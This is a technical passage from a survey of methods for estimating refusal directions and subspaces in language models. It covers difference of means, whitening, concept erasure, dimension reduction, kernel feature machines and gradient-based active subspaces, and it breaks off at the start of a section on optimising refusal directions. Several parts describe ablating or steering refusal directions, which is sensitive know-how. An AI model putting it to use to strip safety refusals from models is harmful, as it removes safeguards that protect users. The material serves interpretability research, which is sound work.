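The cosine is lowest when the class means differ by the same number of standard deviations along both of these axes and not at all along the others. The earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and 4, meets this condition, so its cosine of 0.8 is the lowest possible for $\kappa = 4$. For $\kappa = 100$ the bound is 0.2, an angle of 79°.

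In real models the angle is large. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the difference of means was 63° to 76° from a direction near the best probe (cosine 0.46 to 0.25). This casts some doubt on using either direction to study the other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does this for theoretical convenience, on the grounds that the two are strongly correlated in the regime it considers.

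Converting between them is simple if the covariance is known. Multiplying the discriminant weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by either $\Sigma$ or $\Sigma_x$ gives a multiple of $\delta$. A reader who has only a published probe and a sample of activations can therefore approximate the mean shift up to scale, if the probe is close to the discriminant.

### Why researchers often skip whitening

The most immediate obstacle is the one noted earlier: with fewer prompts than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse. The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting:

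$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

It is tempting to make $\lambda$ as small as the computer allows, but Sadeghi and Becker show what happens then. Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis of the directions in which the sampled activations vary around their class means. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $w_\lambda$ tends to the direction of

$$(I - QQ^{\top})\,\delta,$$

the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the observed within-class variation. All the harmful training prompts get one identical score along this direction, and all the harmless ones get another. The separation is perfect, but it would be just as perfect with shuffled labels.

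With a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only where it is nonzero, the result depends on which covariance is used. The pseudo-inverse of the overall covariance $\Sigma_x$ gives the same limit, $(I-QQ^{\top})\delta$. The pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ gives a direction inside the span of $Q$, orthogonal to that limit. When the covariance is invertible, both matrices give the same direction, so someone switching between them might not expect the result to change.

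A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate more stable but adds a bias that more data won't remove unless the researcher also reduces $\lambda$. Along a principal axis with variance $e$, ridge regularisation weights the mean difference by $1/(e+\lambda)$ instead of $1/e$. It therefore whitens axes with variance far above $\lambda$ almost fully and those with variance far below $\lambda$ hardly at all. Shrinkage, which replaces $\Sigma$ with a weighted average of $\Sigma$ and a spherical covariance, gives the same family of directions. The two covariances have equal weight when $\lambda = \tau$, where $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Sadeghi and Becker's probes were typically most accurate at this setting. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it would give a direction 21° from the central one and 16° from the mean shift.

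The best $\lambda$ also varies between studies. Sadeghi and Becker found that $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3 12B, so a raw value of $\lambda$ chosen for one model can't be reused in another. Multiples of $\tau$ transfer better, but the best multiple can still change. In Llama, it rose from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$ when they used shorter texts for the sentiment probe. Cross-validation can find a $\lambda$ that predicts well, but the most accurate detector at a given sample size need not be the direction closest to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

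Whitening may still make a probe less reliant on spurious features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) analyses activations made up of a core feature equal to the label, a larger spurious feature correlated with it, and noise. Suppose both features take the values $\pm1$, the spurious one agrees with the label three times in four, and its scale is four times as large. The difference of means then gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core one. The paper proves that a whitened probe relies on the core feature alone, but the proof requires a core feature that doesn't vary within a class and more examples than dimensions. Harmfulness surely varies among harmful prompts, and refusal studies seldom have that many prompts, so the benefit for refusal is likely to be smaller.

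### Linear erasure and worst-case steering

Researchers who intervene on activations have a further reason to use the plain difference of means. Linear erasure means changing activations so that no linear classifier can predict a label from them better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the class means are equal. For any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced with its class mean. If the class means are equal, the classifier's output after this replacement is constant, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear classifier achieves a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

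An affine map $x \mapsto Px + b$ therefore erases a yes-or-no label if and only if $P\delta = 0$. Projecting out the mean difference $\delta$ satisfies this condition, but projecting out $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ generally does not, as in the two-dimensional example.

Many maps satisfy $P\delta = 0$, and the paper derives the one that changes activations least on average, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For two classes its formula reduces to

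$$x' = x - \frac{w^{\top}(x-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The map measures the label with the whitened direction and makes the correction along the unwhitened one. In the two-dimensional example, with equal classes and overall mean zero, its average squared change is 3.75, against 4.65 for directional ablation of $\delta$. The saving depends on an accurate covariance, whereas directional ablation needs only the means. If the label of each prompt is known when the edit is made, no covariance is needed at all. A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that worked on LEACE, derives the smallest edit for that case, and for two classes it amounts to $x' = x - (Y-\pi)\,\delta$, which slides each class along $\delta$ until the means meet.

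*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes at most one whitened direction, and that a linear score can still rank the classes well after erasure has made their means equal. For example, suppose that every harmless prompt scores 0, while harmful prompts score 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one 90 per cent of the time, an AUROC of 0.9. A researcher who ablates a refusal direction and then trains a probe may therefore still find some signal.

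An earlier EleutherAI post, from 2023, gives a similar justification for activation addition. Suppose that the model's later layers read a concept through an unknown linear score $\beta^{\top}x$, and that this score predicts the researcher's label at least slightly better than a constant does. Then $\beta^{\top}\delta$ must be positive, but the component of $\beta$ orthogonal to $\delta$ could point anywhere. If a steering vector has any component orthogonal to $\delta$, adding it would lower the score for some permissible $\beta$. Only a vector in the direction of $\delta$ raises the score for every permissible $\beta$.

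The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, which can be arbitrarily small. It also assumes that the later layers are linear. Still, Sadeghi and Becker's results fit the idea reasonably well. They predicted how strongly each of 14 directions would steer at an equal side effect, assuming that only the component along $\delta$ matters. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate, particularly in Gemma, where most directions steered more strongly than predicted.

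### Finding more than one direction with two labels

Two class means differ along only one direction, so any further directions must be estimated from the spread of the activations. Let $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the covariances of the harmful and harmless activations, and $V_1$ and $V_0$ the same covariances in whitened coordinates. For paired prompts, let $\Sigma_D$ be the covariance of the paired differences $x_i^+ - x_i^-$. If the pairs are grouped into clusters, let $\delta_j$ be the mean difference in cluster $j$ and $\rho_j$ the cluster's share of the pairs.

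| Method | Matrix decomposed or criterion maximised | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sliced average variance estimation | $\pi(I-V_1)^2 + (1-\pi)(I-V_0)^2$ | Linearity and constant covariance |
| Difference of covariances | $V_1 - V_0$ | Linearity and constant covariance |
| Likelihood-based reduction | $\log\lvert U^{\top}\Sigma_x U\rvert - \pi\log\lvert U^{\top}\Sigma_1 U\rvert - (1-\pi)\log\lvert U^{\top}\Sigma_0 U\rvert$ | Each class is Gaussian |
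| Contrastive covariance | $\Sigma_1 - r\,\Sigma_0 + \tfrac{1-r}{4}\,\delta\delta^{\top}$ | The behaviour makes harmful activations vary more |
| Singular vectors of paired differences | $\delta\delta^{\top} + \Sigma_D$ | The behaviour dominates the differences |
| Cluster means of paired differences | $\sum_j \rho_j\,\delta_j\delta_j^{\top}$ | Clusters match kinds of the behaviour |

Cook and Weisberg proposed **sliced average variance estimation** in 1991 to handle symmetric responses. In whitened coordinates the overall variance is 1 in every direction, so if a class has a different variance along some direction, that direction carries information about the label. In the symmetric example, where the label is 1 when $|x_1|>1$, the variance of $x_1$ is 2.53 in one class and 0.29 in the other. The leading eigenvector of the method's matrix is therefore the first axis, which the difference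 of means misses. As in sliced inverse regression, the last step multiplies the eigenvectors by $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$.

Besides linearity, the method assumes that the covariance of $x$ given $B^{\top}x$ is the same for every value of $B^{\top}x$. Under both conditions, the directions it finds lie in the central subspace, and Cook and Forzani note that mild further conditions guarantee that they span that subspace.

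Sliced average variance estimation is less sensitive to a mean shift than sliced inverse regression. If the two classes have the same covariance, the leading eigenvalue of sliced inverse regression is $q = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$, the share of variance along the whitened direction that lies between the classes. For sliced average variance estimation it is $q^2$, so a behaviour with $q = 0.1$ gives a signal of 0.01 instead of 0.1. This difference matters more for subtler behaviours than for harmful versus harmless prompts, which are usually easy to separate and so have $q$ near 1.

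The main difficulty is having too few prompts. With 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a model with thousands of dimensions, the centred activations span only 255 dimensions. After whitening within these dimensions, each class has variance 2 in 127 of them and 0 in the other 128, whatever the prompts are. Both $(I-V_1)^2$ and $(I-V_0)^2$ therefore equal the identity matrix, and so does their average. Its eigenvalues are all equal, so the method can't pick out any direction.

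One way to avoid this problem is to first project the activations onto a few dozen principal components computed from both classes together. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for sentiment in two Gemma-2 models, the top ten directions of the pooled activations captured at least 95 per cent of the squared length of the difference of means, while the top ten from either class alone captured about 10 per cent. Pooling helps because the gap between the classes adds variance along $\delta$. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and for political leaning, and the projection may discard directions in which only the covariances differ. The same study steers with conceptors, soft projections that shrink weaker pooled directions more. Conceptors ignore the class labels, so they also keep strong directions unrelated to the concept.

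**Difference of covariances.** Cook and Lee, in *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression*, studied several methods for yes-or-no labels in 1999 and added this one. It is closely related to sliced average variance estimation, because

$$I - V_1 = (1-\pi)(V_0 - V_1) + \pi(1-\pi)\,aa^{\top},$$

and similarly for $V_0$. With two labels, sliced average variance estimation therefore combines the whitened mean difference $a$ with the eigenvectors of $V_1 - V_0$. Looking at them separately has the advantage that a researcher can see which directions come from a shift and which from a change in spread. On its own, the difference of covariances finds nothing when the two classes have equal covariances, however far apart their means are.

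**Likelihood-based reduction.** Cook and Forzani choose the subspace, with orthonormal basis $U$, that maximises the criterion in the table. The determinants measure the volume of the projected point clouds, so the criterion is larger when the individual classes are compact compared with the pooled data. A difference between classes in either mean or spread raises it. Normality matters less than one might expect, since with unlimited data the method targets the same subspace as sliced average variance estimation even when the classes are not Gaussian.

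In simulations with 500 observations and 8 or 20 variables, the likelihood method was usually at least as accurate as the alternatives. Sliced inverse regression was slightly better when there was only a weak linear trend, probably because the likelihood method wastes data on estimating covariances that don't differ. The likelihood estimate has no closed form, and the search for it can end in a local maximum, so Cook and Forzani start from the better of two simpler estimates.

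A refusal study has 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, rather than 500 observations and 8 variables. With fewer prompts than dimensions, some directions have zero within-class variance in the sample, and the criterion is infinite along them. Like sliced average variance estimation, the method is therefore usable only after a preliminary step that greatly reduces the number of dimensions.

**Contrastive covariance.** The method that Xenos and colleagues tested against a planted difference in topic does not invert a covariance matrix. It computes the scatter matrix of each concept's activations around the average of all the class means. It then subtracts $r$ times the average scatter matrix of the other concepts from the target's, and takes the top $k$ eigenvectors of the result. Projecting the target's mean shift onto the $k$-dimensional subspace they span gives a single steering vector.

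With one harmful and one harmless class, the two means are equally far from their midpoint, so their contributions partly cancel and leave the matrix in the table. At $r=1$, one of the defaults that Xenos and colleagues recommend, they cancel completely and the matrix is $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$. The subspace then consists of directions along which harmful activations vary more than harmless ones. If the covariances are equal, sampling noise determines the subspace. If refusal training has made harmful activations more alike along the refusal direction, the projection would remove the direction the researcher wants.

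The two-class case can still work. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, from which the researchers took truthful and untruthful sentences, Gemma-2 9B scored 89.3 out of 100 for being both truthful and informative when steered with $r=1$ and $k=32$, and 84.8 when steered with the difference of means. None of the researchers' four benchmarks measured refusal.

**Singular vectors of paired differences.** When each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, a researcher can stack the differences of their activations into a matrix and take its leading singular vectors. Without centring, these are the eigenvectors of $\delta\delta^{\top}+\Sigma_D$. The first is close to $\delta$ if $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is much larger than the variance of the differences in any direction. Otherwise it can even be orthogonal to $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ has length 2 along the first axis, and the differences have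 variance 1 along that axis and 9 along the second, then $\delta\delta^{\top}+\Sigma_D$ is diagonal with entries 5 and 9, and its leading eigenvector is the second axis. Closely matched pairs reduce this risk. Later singular vectors describe how the differences vary from pair to pair, which could reflect topic or length as easily as refusal.

Xenos and colleagues used an unpaired version as a baseline. It subtracts the mean of one class from every activation in the other, takes the top singular vector, and chooses that vector's sign to match the difference of means. In Gemma-2 9B it scored below the difference of means on all four benchmarks, though on three of them the gap was less than two per cent or just 0.04 on a two-point scale.

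Another option is to group the paired differences and use the span of the group means. If the groups are fixed in advance, for example by category of harm, this is sliced inverse regression with finer slices and no whitening, and it can show that different categories shift the activations in different directions. If an algorithm finds the clusters in the activations themselves, their means differ by construction. For example, cutting a single normal cloud in half across an axis with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives two halves with means $1.6\sigma$ apart. So $k$ clusters will usually yield $k$ independent directions even if the behaviour has only one.

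Estimating a single direction repeatedly from limited samples can also produce a set of different directions. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 logistic probes for each concept, each on a random draw of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts. They summarised the probes' weights by the mean and variance of each coordinate, and presented the resulting distribution of vectors as a concept subspace. Larger draws would shrink this distribution towards a point, so its width measures the uncertainty of a single estimated direction.

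## Estimating from averaged gradients

Class means and covariances describe how activations differ between two groups of prompts. A researcher can also take a function of the activation, such as the probability that a prompt is harmful or the log-odds that the model refuses, and use its gradients to find the directions in which it changes. This method can find several directions even when the label is binary, and it doesn't require a linearity condition. The subspace it finds depends on the function.

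### Why gradients reveal a subspace

Recall that if $f$ is a ridge function, $f(x) = h(U^{\top}x)$ for an orthonormal basis $U$ of some $k$-dimensional subspace, then every gradient $\nabla f(x) = U\,\nabla h(U^{\top}x)$ lies in that subspace. One gradient gives one direction, and gradients at other activations may give others. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines them:

$$M = \mathrm{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\big] = U\,\mathrm{E}\big[\nabla h\,\nabla h^{\top}\big]\,U^{\top}, \qquad v^{\top}Mv = \mathrm{E}\big[(\nabla f(x)^{\top}v)^2\big].$$

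The second formula is the average squared slope of $f$ along a unit vector $v$. The eigenvectors of $M$ with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span the whole subspace, unless $f$ has zero average squared slope along some direction in it. This can happen if the sample is too narrow. For example, if a direction affects refusal only for disguised requests, $f$ has zero slope along it on a sample of plainly worded ones.

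Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector (Constantine and Doostan, 2017, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis with active subspaces*). *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) proves that no $r$-dimensional subspace captures more of the average squared gradient than the span of the top $r$ eigenvectors. If the $r$th eigenvalue is larger than the next one, every other $r$-dimensional subspace captures less.

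The outer product matters because gradients can cancel when averaged. Take $f(x) = x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is standard normal. The gradient $(2x_1, 0)$ averages to zero, but $M$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0, so it recovers the first axis. A linear fit would miss this axis, as Constantine and Doostan note, just as the difference of means does for a symmetric label. In general, $M$ equals $\bar g\bar g^{\top}$ plus the covariance of the gradients, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The ratio of $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ to the sum of the eigenvalues of $M$ is therefore a simple check on whether one average direction is enough. It is 1 if all gradients are identical and 0 in this example.

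The ranking of the eigenvectors depends on the units. Suppose the typical slope of $f$ is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, but activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. The first axis ranks higher in $M$, although a change of one standard deviation along the second typically changes $f$ twice as much. Constantine and Doostan assume inputs that already have variance 1 in every direction. The equivalent for activations is to use $\Sigma_x^{1/2}M\Sigma_x^{1/2}$, which measures slopes per standard deviation.

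### Gradients of a fitted predictor

Let $f(x) = \mathrm{E}[Y \mid x]$ be the average label at activation $x$. The range of $M$ is then the central mean subspace, which for a yes-or-no label is the central subspace. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the log-odds of the label are $w^{\top}x + c$ with $w = (1, 0.5)$, so

$$\nabla f(x) = f(x)\,\big(1-f(x)\big)\,w.$$

Every gradient points along $(1, 0.5)$, and so does the only eigenvector of $M$ with a nonzero eigenvalue. This eigenvector does not point along the mean-shift direction $(1,2)$.

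In practice nobody knows $f$, so a researcher fits a predictor to the labels and differentiates that. Statisticians studied the matrix $M$ in the 1990s as one of several "average derivative functionals". Yingcun Xia and colleagues built on this in 2002 with a method called the outer product of gradients. At each data point $x_j$, it fits a linear regression that gives the most weight to nearby points:

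$$\min_{a_j,\,b_j}\ \sum_i \kappa_{ij}\,\big(Y_i - a_j - b_j^{\top}(x_i - x_j)\big)^2.$$

The weight $\kappa_{ij}$ decreases as the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ grows, and the slope $b_j$ estimates the gradient at $x_j$. The average of $b_jb_j^{\top}$ over the data estimates $M$. The same work introduced minimum average variance estimation, which fits the local regressions and the subspace together.

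Language model activations have too many dimensions for local regressions. Each $b_j$ has $d$ entries, so with $d = 4096$ every prompt would need thousands of near neighbours. Fitting one function to all the data needs fewer points, but Constantine and Doostan note that a linear fit returns only one direction and that a quadratic fit in $d$ variables needs more than $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ samples, which is 8.4 million for $d = 4096$.

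The subspace can also be estimated by training a neural network whose first layer projects the data onto $k$ dimensions, then reading the subspace from that layer's weights. Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, prove that the estimate converges to the central mean subspace. They measured error as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the projection matrices. In a simulation with six variables, three relevant directions and 1,000 observations, the network's average error was 0.075, against 0.92 for minimum average variance estimation. One of the three directions affected the response only through a jump, which may explain part of the gap, because a jump has zero slope everywhere except at its threshold. In another simulation with a noisier response, the network did worse than sliced average variance estimation, with an error of 1.20 against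 0.37.

A similar difficulty arises if harmful and harmless prompts form well-separated clusters. The probability of the label is then close to 0 throughout one cluster and close to 1 throughout the other, and it changes only in the gap between them, where there are no prompts. The slope of a fitted predictor therefore depends on how the method interpolates across the gap, which is another form of the non-uniqueness that separated clusters cause.

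### The Recursive Feature Machine

Kernel ridge regression predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to each training activation, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$. The kernel $K$ falls with distance, and the gradient of $f$ has an explicit formula. The difficulty in thousands of dimensions is that irrelevant coordinates dominate the distances. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes the Recursive Feature Machine, which uses the gradients to correct the distances:

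1. Start with the identity matrix as $M$.
2. Compute the kernel between all pairs of training prompts from distances that $M$ defines, for example $K_M(u,v) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(u-v)^{\top}M(u-v)}\big)$, where $L$ sets the kernel's width.
3. Fit the labels $y$ by kernel ridge regression, $\alpha = (K_M + \lambda I)^{-1}y$.
4. Differentiate the fitted $f$ at every training prompt, and make the average outer product of the gradients the new $M$.
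5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then take the leading eigenvectors of $M$.

If the predictor hardly changes along some direction, the new $M$ gives that direction almost no weight. Prompts that differ only in this direction become near neighbours, so the next fit can use more of them at once. Many versions raise $M$ to a power in step 4, most often 1/2, according to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026). The power controls how abruptly the distances change. For example, if the slopes along two axes differ by a factor of ten, $M$ stretches one axis ten times as much as the other, while $M^{1/2}$ stretches it only about three times as much.

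A single round can be enough in theory. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove that the subspace can be recovered from the gradients with fewer samples than accurate prediction requires.

Poor settings can still bias the result. Suppose the kernel is Gaussian and very wide, the labels have mean zero, and $\lambda$ is very large. Then $\alpha$ is nearly $y/\lambda$, and each kernel's gradient is nearly proportional to $x_i - x$, so

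$$\nabla f(x) \propto \sum_i y_i\,(x_i - x) = \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which is a multiple of the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, the first round would return $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,0.5)$, and the next round would start from the wrong distances.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applied the algorithm to language model activations. It recommends the method over a linear probe when the label depends on several directions or depends nonlinearly on one. Otherwise, a linear probe estimates the same direction and is simpler to fit.

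Many applications keep only the top eigenvector as a steering direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, show that its effect depends heavily on the token position. They extracted directions for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1 8B from the tokens at the end of the chat template. Using activations from the marker that opens the assistant's header, they could steer the model towards 75 per cent of the fears in their benchmark, compared with 10 per cent using the marker that closes it, two tokens later. For moods, the opening marker gave 73 per cent and the closing marker 99 per cent. The difference of means showed a similar pattern, so the cause lies in the activations rather than in the gradients.

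### The adaptation to refusal

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, estimated several refusal directions at once with the algorithm in four Qwen3 reasoning models and Qwen2.5 7B. Winninger used 720 multilingual pairs of harmful and harmless requests, 500 of them for training. The two requests in each pair had a similar topic and sentence structure, such as a request for a strategy to hack into a government database and a request for a strategy to secure one.

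Winninger found that the algorithm often failed to converge when the first rounds missed the main direction. To prevent this, Winninger first trained a linear probe with weights $w$ and started from

$$M_0 = \beta\,ww^{\top} + (1-\beta)\,\Sigma_{10},$$

where $\Sigma_{10}$ is the activations' covariance restricted to its ten leading principal components. The second change was a moving average. Instead of replacing $M$ in each round, Winninger set it to $(1-\gamma)M + \gamma\widehat M$, where $\widehat M$ is the new average outer product. Winninger compared starting matrices on only four layers of Qwen3 8B, and does not claim that this one is the best.

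The covariance term is there because the probe alone would trap the algorithm. The gradient of the kernel in step 2 is

$$\nabla_x K_M(x,x_i) = -\frac{K_M(x,x_i)}{L\,\sqrt{(x-x_i)^{\top}M(x-x_i)}}\;M(x-x_i),$$

so every gradient of $f$ is $M$ times some vector. If $M = ww^{\top}$, every gradient is a multiple of $w$, and so is every later estimate. The same algebra limits Winninger's own version. All its estimates lie in the span of $w$ and the ten principal components, which is at most 11 of the thousands of dimensions. The moving average does not enlarge this space. If the model's refusal depends on a direction in which activations vary little, the algorithm can find it only to the extent that the probe already has. Starting from the identity is less restrictive, since the gradients can then lie anywhere in the span of the differences between activations.

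The method's main attraction is its speed. Winninger compares it with refusal cone optimisation, which searches for directions by running the model forwards and backwards about a thousand times. On the same laptop, the optimisation took hours, while the Recursive Feature Machine took seconds because it uses recorded activations and doesn't rerun the model. For 1,000 prompts and 5,000 dimensions, computing the kernel takes about $5\times10^9$ operations and an eigendecomposition takes about $10^{11}$, compared with roughly $10^{18}$ for the optimisation.

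The labels record whether a prompt is harmful, so the predictor estimates harmfulness, and the target is the central subspace of the prompt label. Winninger describes the leading eigenvectors as the directions along which the predictor, and therefore the refusal decision, changes fastest. The labels alone do not establish this link to refusal, which may depend on different directions. Winninger tested the link by ablation and found that, in the larger models, ablating several eigenvectors had more effect than ablating one, but acknowledges that it is unclear what exactly the subspace represents.

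### Gradients of the model's own refusal

A researcher can estimate the read-out subspace by differentiating the model. Let $f$ be the log-odds of refusal, the same score that Arditi and colleagues used to compare candidate directions. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of $f$ with respect to the activation at any layer and position, with one backward pass per prompt. If the $n$ gradients are the rows of a matrix $G$, the right singular vectors of $G$ are the eigenvectors of $M = G^{\top}G/n$.

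The span of the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues is called an active subspace. Trent Russi used the term in work on chemical kinetics, and Paul Constantine and colleagues developed the idea into a general method for computer simulations. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) analyses how many sampled gradients are needed to estimate the subspace reliably.

In the two-dimensional example, the later layers read only the first coordinate, so $f(x) = h(x_1)$ and

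$$\nabla f(x) = \big(h'(x_1),\,0\big), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{E}[h'(x_1)^2] & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model's gradients point along $(1,0)$, while those of a predictor fitted to the labels point along $(1,0.5)$, and each direction is correct for its own target.

This approach needs no labels, regression or inverse of a covariance matrix. The model's output has no random noise, so one can check the result as Constantine and Doostan recommend, by plotting $f(x)$ against $\hat{u}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{u}$ is the leading eigenvector. If the points fall on a curve, one direction is enough. In a simulation with fixed inputs, scatter means that $f$ also depends on other directions or that $\hat{u}$ is inaccurate. In a transformer, scatter can also come from the other token positions, which differ from prompt to prompt.

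However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose $f(x) = 10\tanh(x_1)$ and a harmful prompt has $x_1 = 3$. The slope there is 0.099, so a linear estimate predicts that moving $x_1$ to $-3$ lowers the log-odds by 0.6, while the true drop is 19.9. Harmful prompts that the model refuses with high confidence may therefore give small gradients in the directions that affect refusal most. Using the average gradient along the line from $x_1 = 3$ to $x_1 = -3$ would give the true drop, but some points on that line may be activations that no prompt produces.

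The choice of score can cause saturation as well. Let $R$ be the set of tokens that count as the start of a refusal, $P$ their total probability, $p_k$ the probability of token $k$ and $g_k$ its output weights. With respect to the final activation, after its last rescaling, the gradient of the log-odds is

$$\nabla f = \sum_{k\in R}\frac{p_k}{P}\,g_k \;-\; \sum_{k\notin R}\frac{p_k}{1-P}\,g_k.$$

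The log-odds gradient is the average output weight of the refusal tokens minus that of all other tokens, and it does not shrink as $P$ approaches 1. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives the gradient of the training loss $-\log p_r$ for a particular first token $r$ as $\sum_k p_kg_k - g_r$. This equals $-(1-p_r)$ times the log-odds gradient for $R = \{r\}$, so it shrinks as $p_r$ approaches 1. If the model starts with "I" with probability 0.99, the loss gradient for that token is a hundredth as long as the log-odds gradient and adds a ten-thousandth as much to $M$. An $M$ computed from loss gradients would therefore mostly describe prompts on which the model is undecided.

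### Dependence on the output tokens

The log-odds gradient formula also shows that the estimate depends directly on the list of refusal tokens. Labunets measured a related effect in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. He took 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with a reply beginning with "I", paired each with a refusal phrase from a pool, and computed the gradient of the loss on the phrase's first token. The pools had 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token.

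Labunets summarised the gradients by their stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of $M$ divided by the largest one and equals 1 when all gradients are parallel. The stable rank rose overall with the number of first tokens in every layer examined, and at layer 7 it was about 2.3 times as high as at the last layer. The model and the prompts stayed the same, so part of the apparent dimension of refusal came from the choice of first tokens. Using a single log-odds score for all prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the weights $p_k/P$ still vary between prompts.

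In the same model, Labunets also found an average cosine of 0.56 between the difference of means and the main axis of a set of activation changes, each produced by a small training step. These changes are based on gradients but are not the gradients themselves, so the cosine does not measure the angle between the difference of means and the read-out subspace.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, estimated an active subspace for another output, the letter a model gives in answer to a multiple-choice question about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they took the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the activation just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They scaled each gradient to length one so that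 prompts with large gradients would not dominate, and kept the fewest singular vectors (2, 4, 8 or 16) that captured 90 per cent of the squared length of the gradients on validation prompts.

They then split a difference-of-means steering vector into the part inside this subspace and the part outside. The inside part had only 15.4 per cent of the squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the vector's effect on the letters in new prompts, while the outside part had the rest of the squared length and kept 1 per cent of the effect. Some result like this is to be expected, since they chose the subspace for its influence on the letters. But gradients from one set of prompts could have failed to predict the effects on new prompts or at realistic steering strengths, and their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.83 to 0.96.

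The average gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the whole steering vector. When scaled to the same length, it moved the letters about twice as far. A difference of means can therefore be far from the most effective direction for a particular output.

However, the direction that most effectively changed the choice of letter did not capture the judgement behind that choice. When Gao and colleagues assigned the letters to different answers, the steering vector mostly kept increasing preference for the same letter, whatever it now stood for. They also tested a published refusal direction in two Llama-2 models. It strongly increased the models' preference for the letter that stood for refusing, but did not measurably increase refusals in free text.

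A gradient of refusal log-odds has the same weakness if it uses only the first token of the reply. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses a different score, the log-probability of a fixed response such as "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". This score is also differentiable, but it measures which label the model makes more likely, which may not match what it writes. Comparing the subspaces from several scores is a reasonable precaution, because a direction that appears for only one score probably reflects particular words more than refusal.

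### Averaging gradients without squaring them

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes token directions from plain averages instead of outer products. Its method, the Jacobian lens, uses averaging to keep a general disposition to produce a word and discard effects specific to one context.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) express the strength of a direction in the lens as the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, how constant the effect is over later tokens, and how consistent it is between contexts. Averaging can miss directions whose effect changes sign between prompts because the last factor is small for them. The outer product keeps these directions, but it also keeps effects specific to a few prompts, which can add many small eigenvalues.

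The average gradient also has a link to linear regression. If activations are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma_x$, Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathrm{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(x, f(x)\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit of $f$ to $x$. When $f$ is the probability of the prompt label, this is a multiple of $\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$, the direction that sliced inverse regression finds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines why averaged derivatives approximate the best linear read-out, and how nonlinearity and non-normal activations distort the approximation. Ostrow and colleagues doubt the argument for language models, because a few of their activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

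For refusal, replacing backpropagation with a regression of log-odds on recorded activations has another problem. Across real prompts, the activation at one position varies with those at all the others, so the regression estimate for that position includes effects that reach the output through the others. Backpropagation avoids this by holding the other activations at that layer fixed.

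## Optimising a direction by gradient descent, compared with the difference of means

A researcher can use gradients to search for a direction that controls refusal, instead of averaging them over prompts. The researcher starts from an arbitrary vector, measures how well interventions with it work, and repeatedly changes it slightly in whichever way most improves the result. This procedure is called gradient descent, and Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) applied it to refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* under the name refusal direction optimisation.

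### The objective

The method treats the direction as a free parameter, a vector $r$ of length one, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It minimises a loss with three terms,

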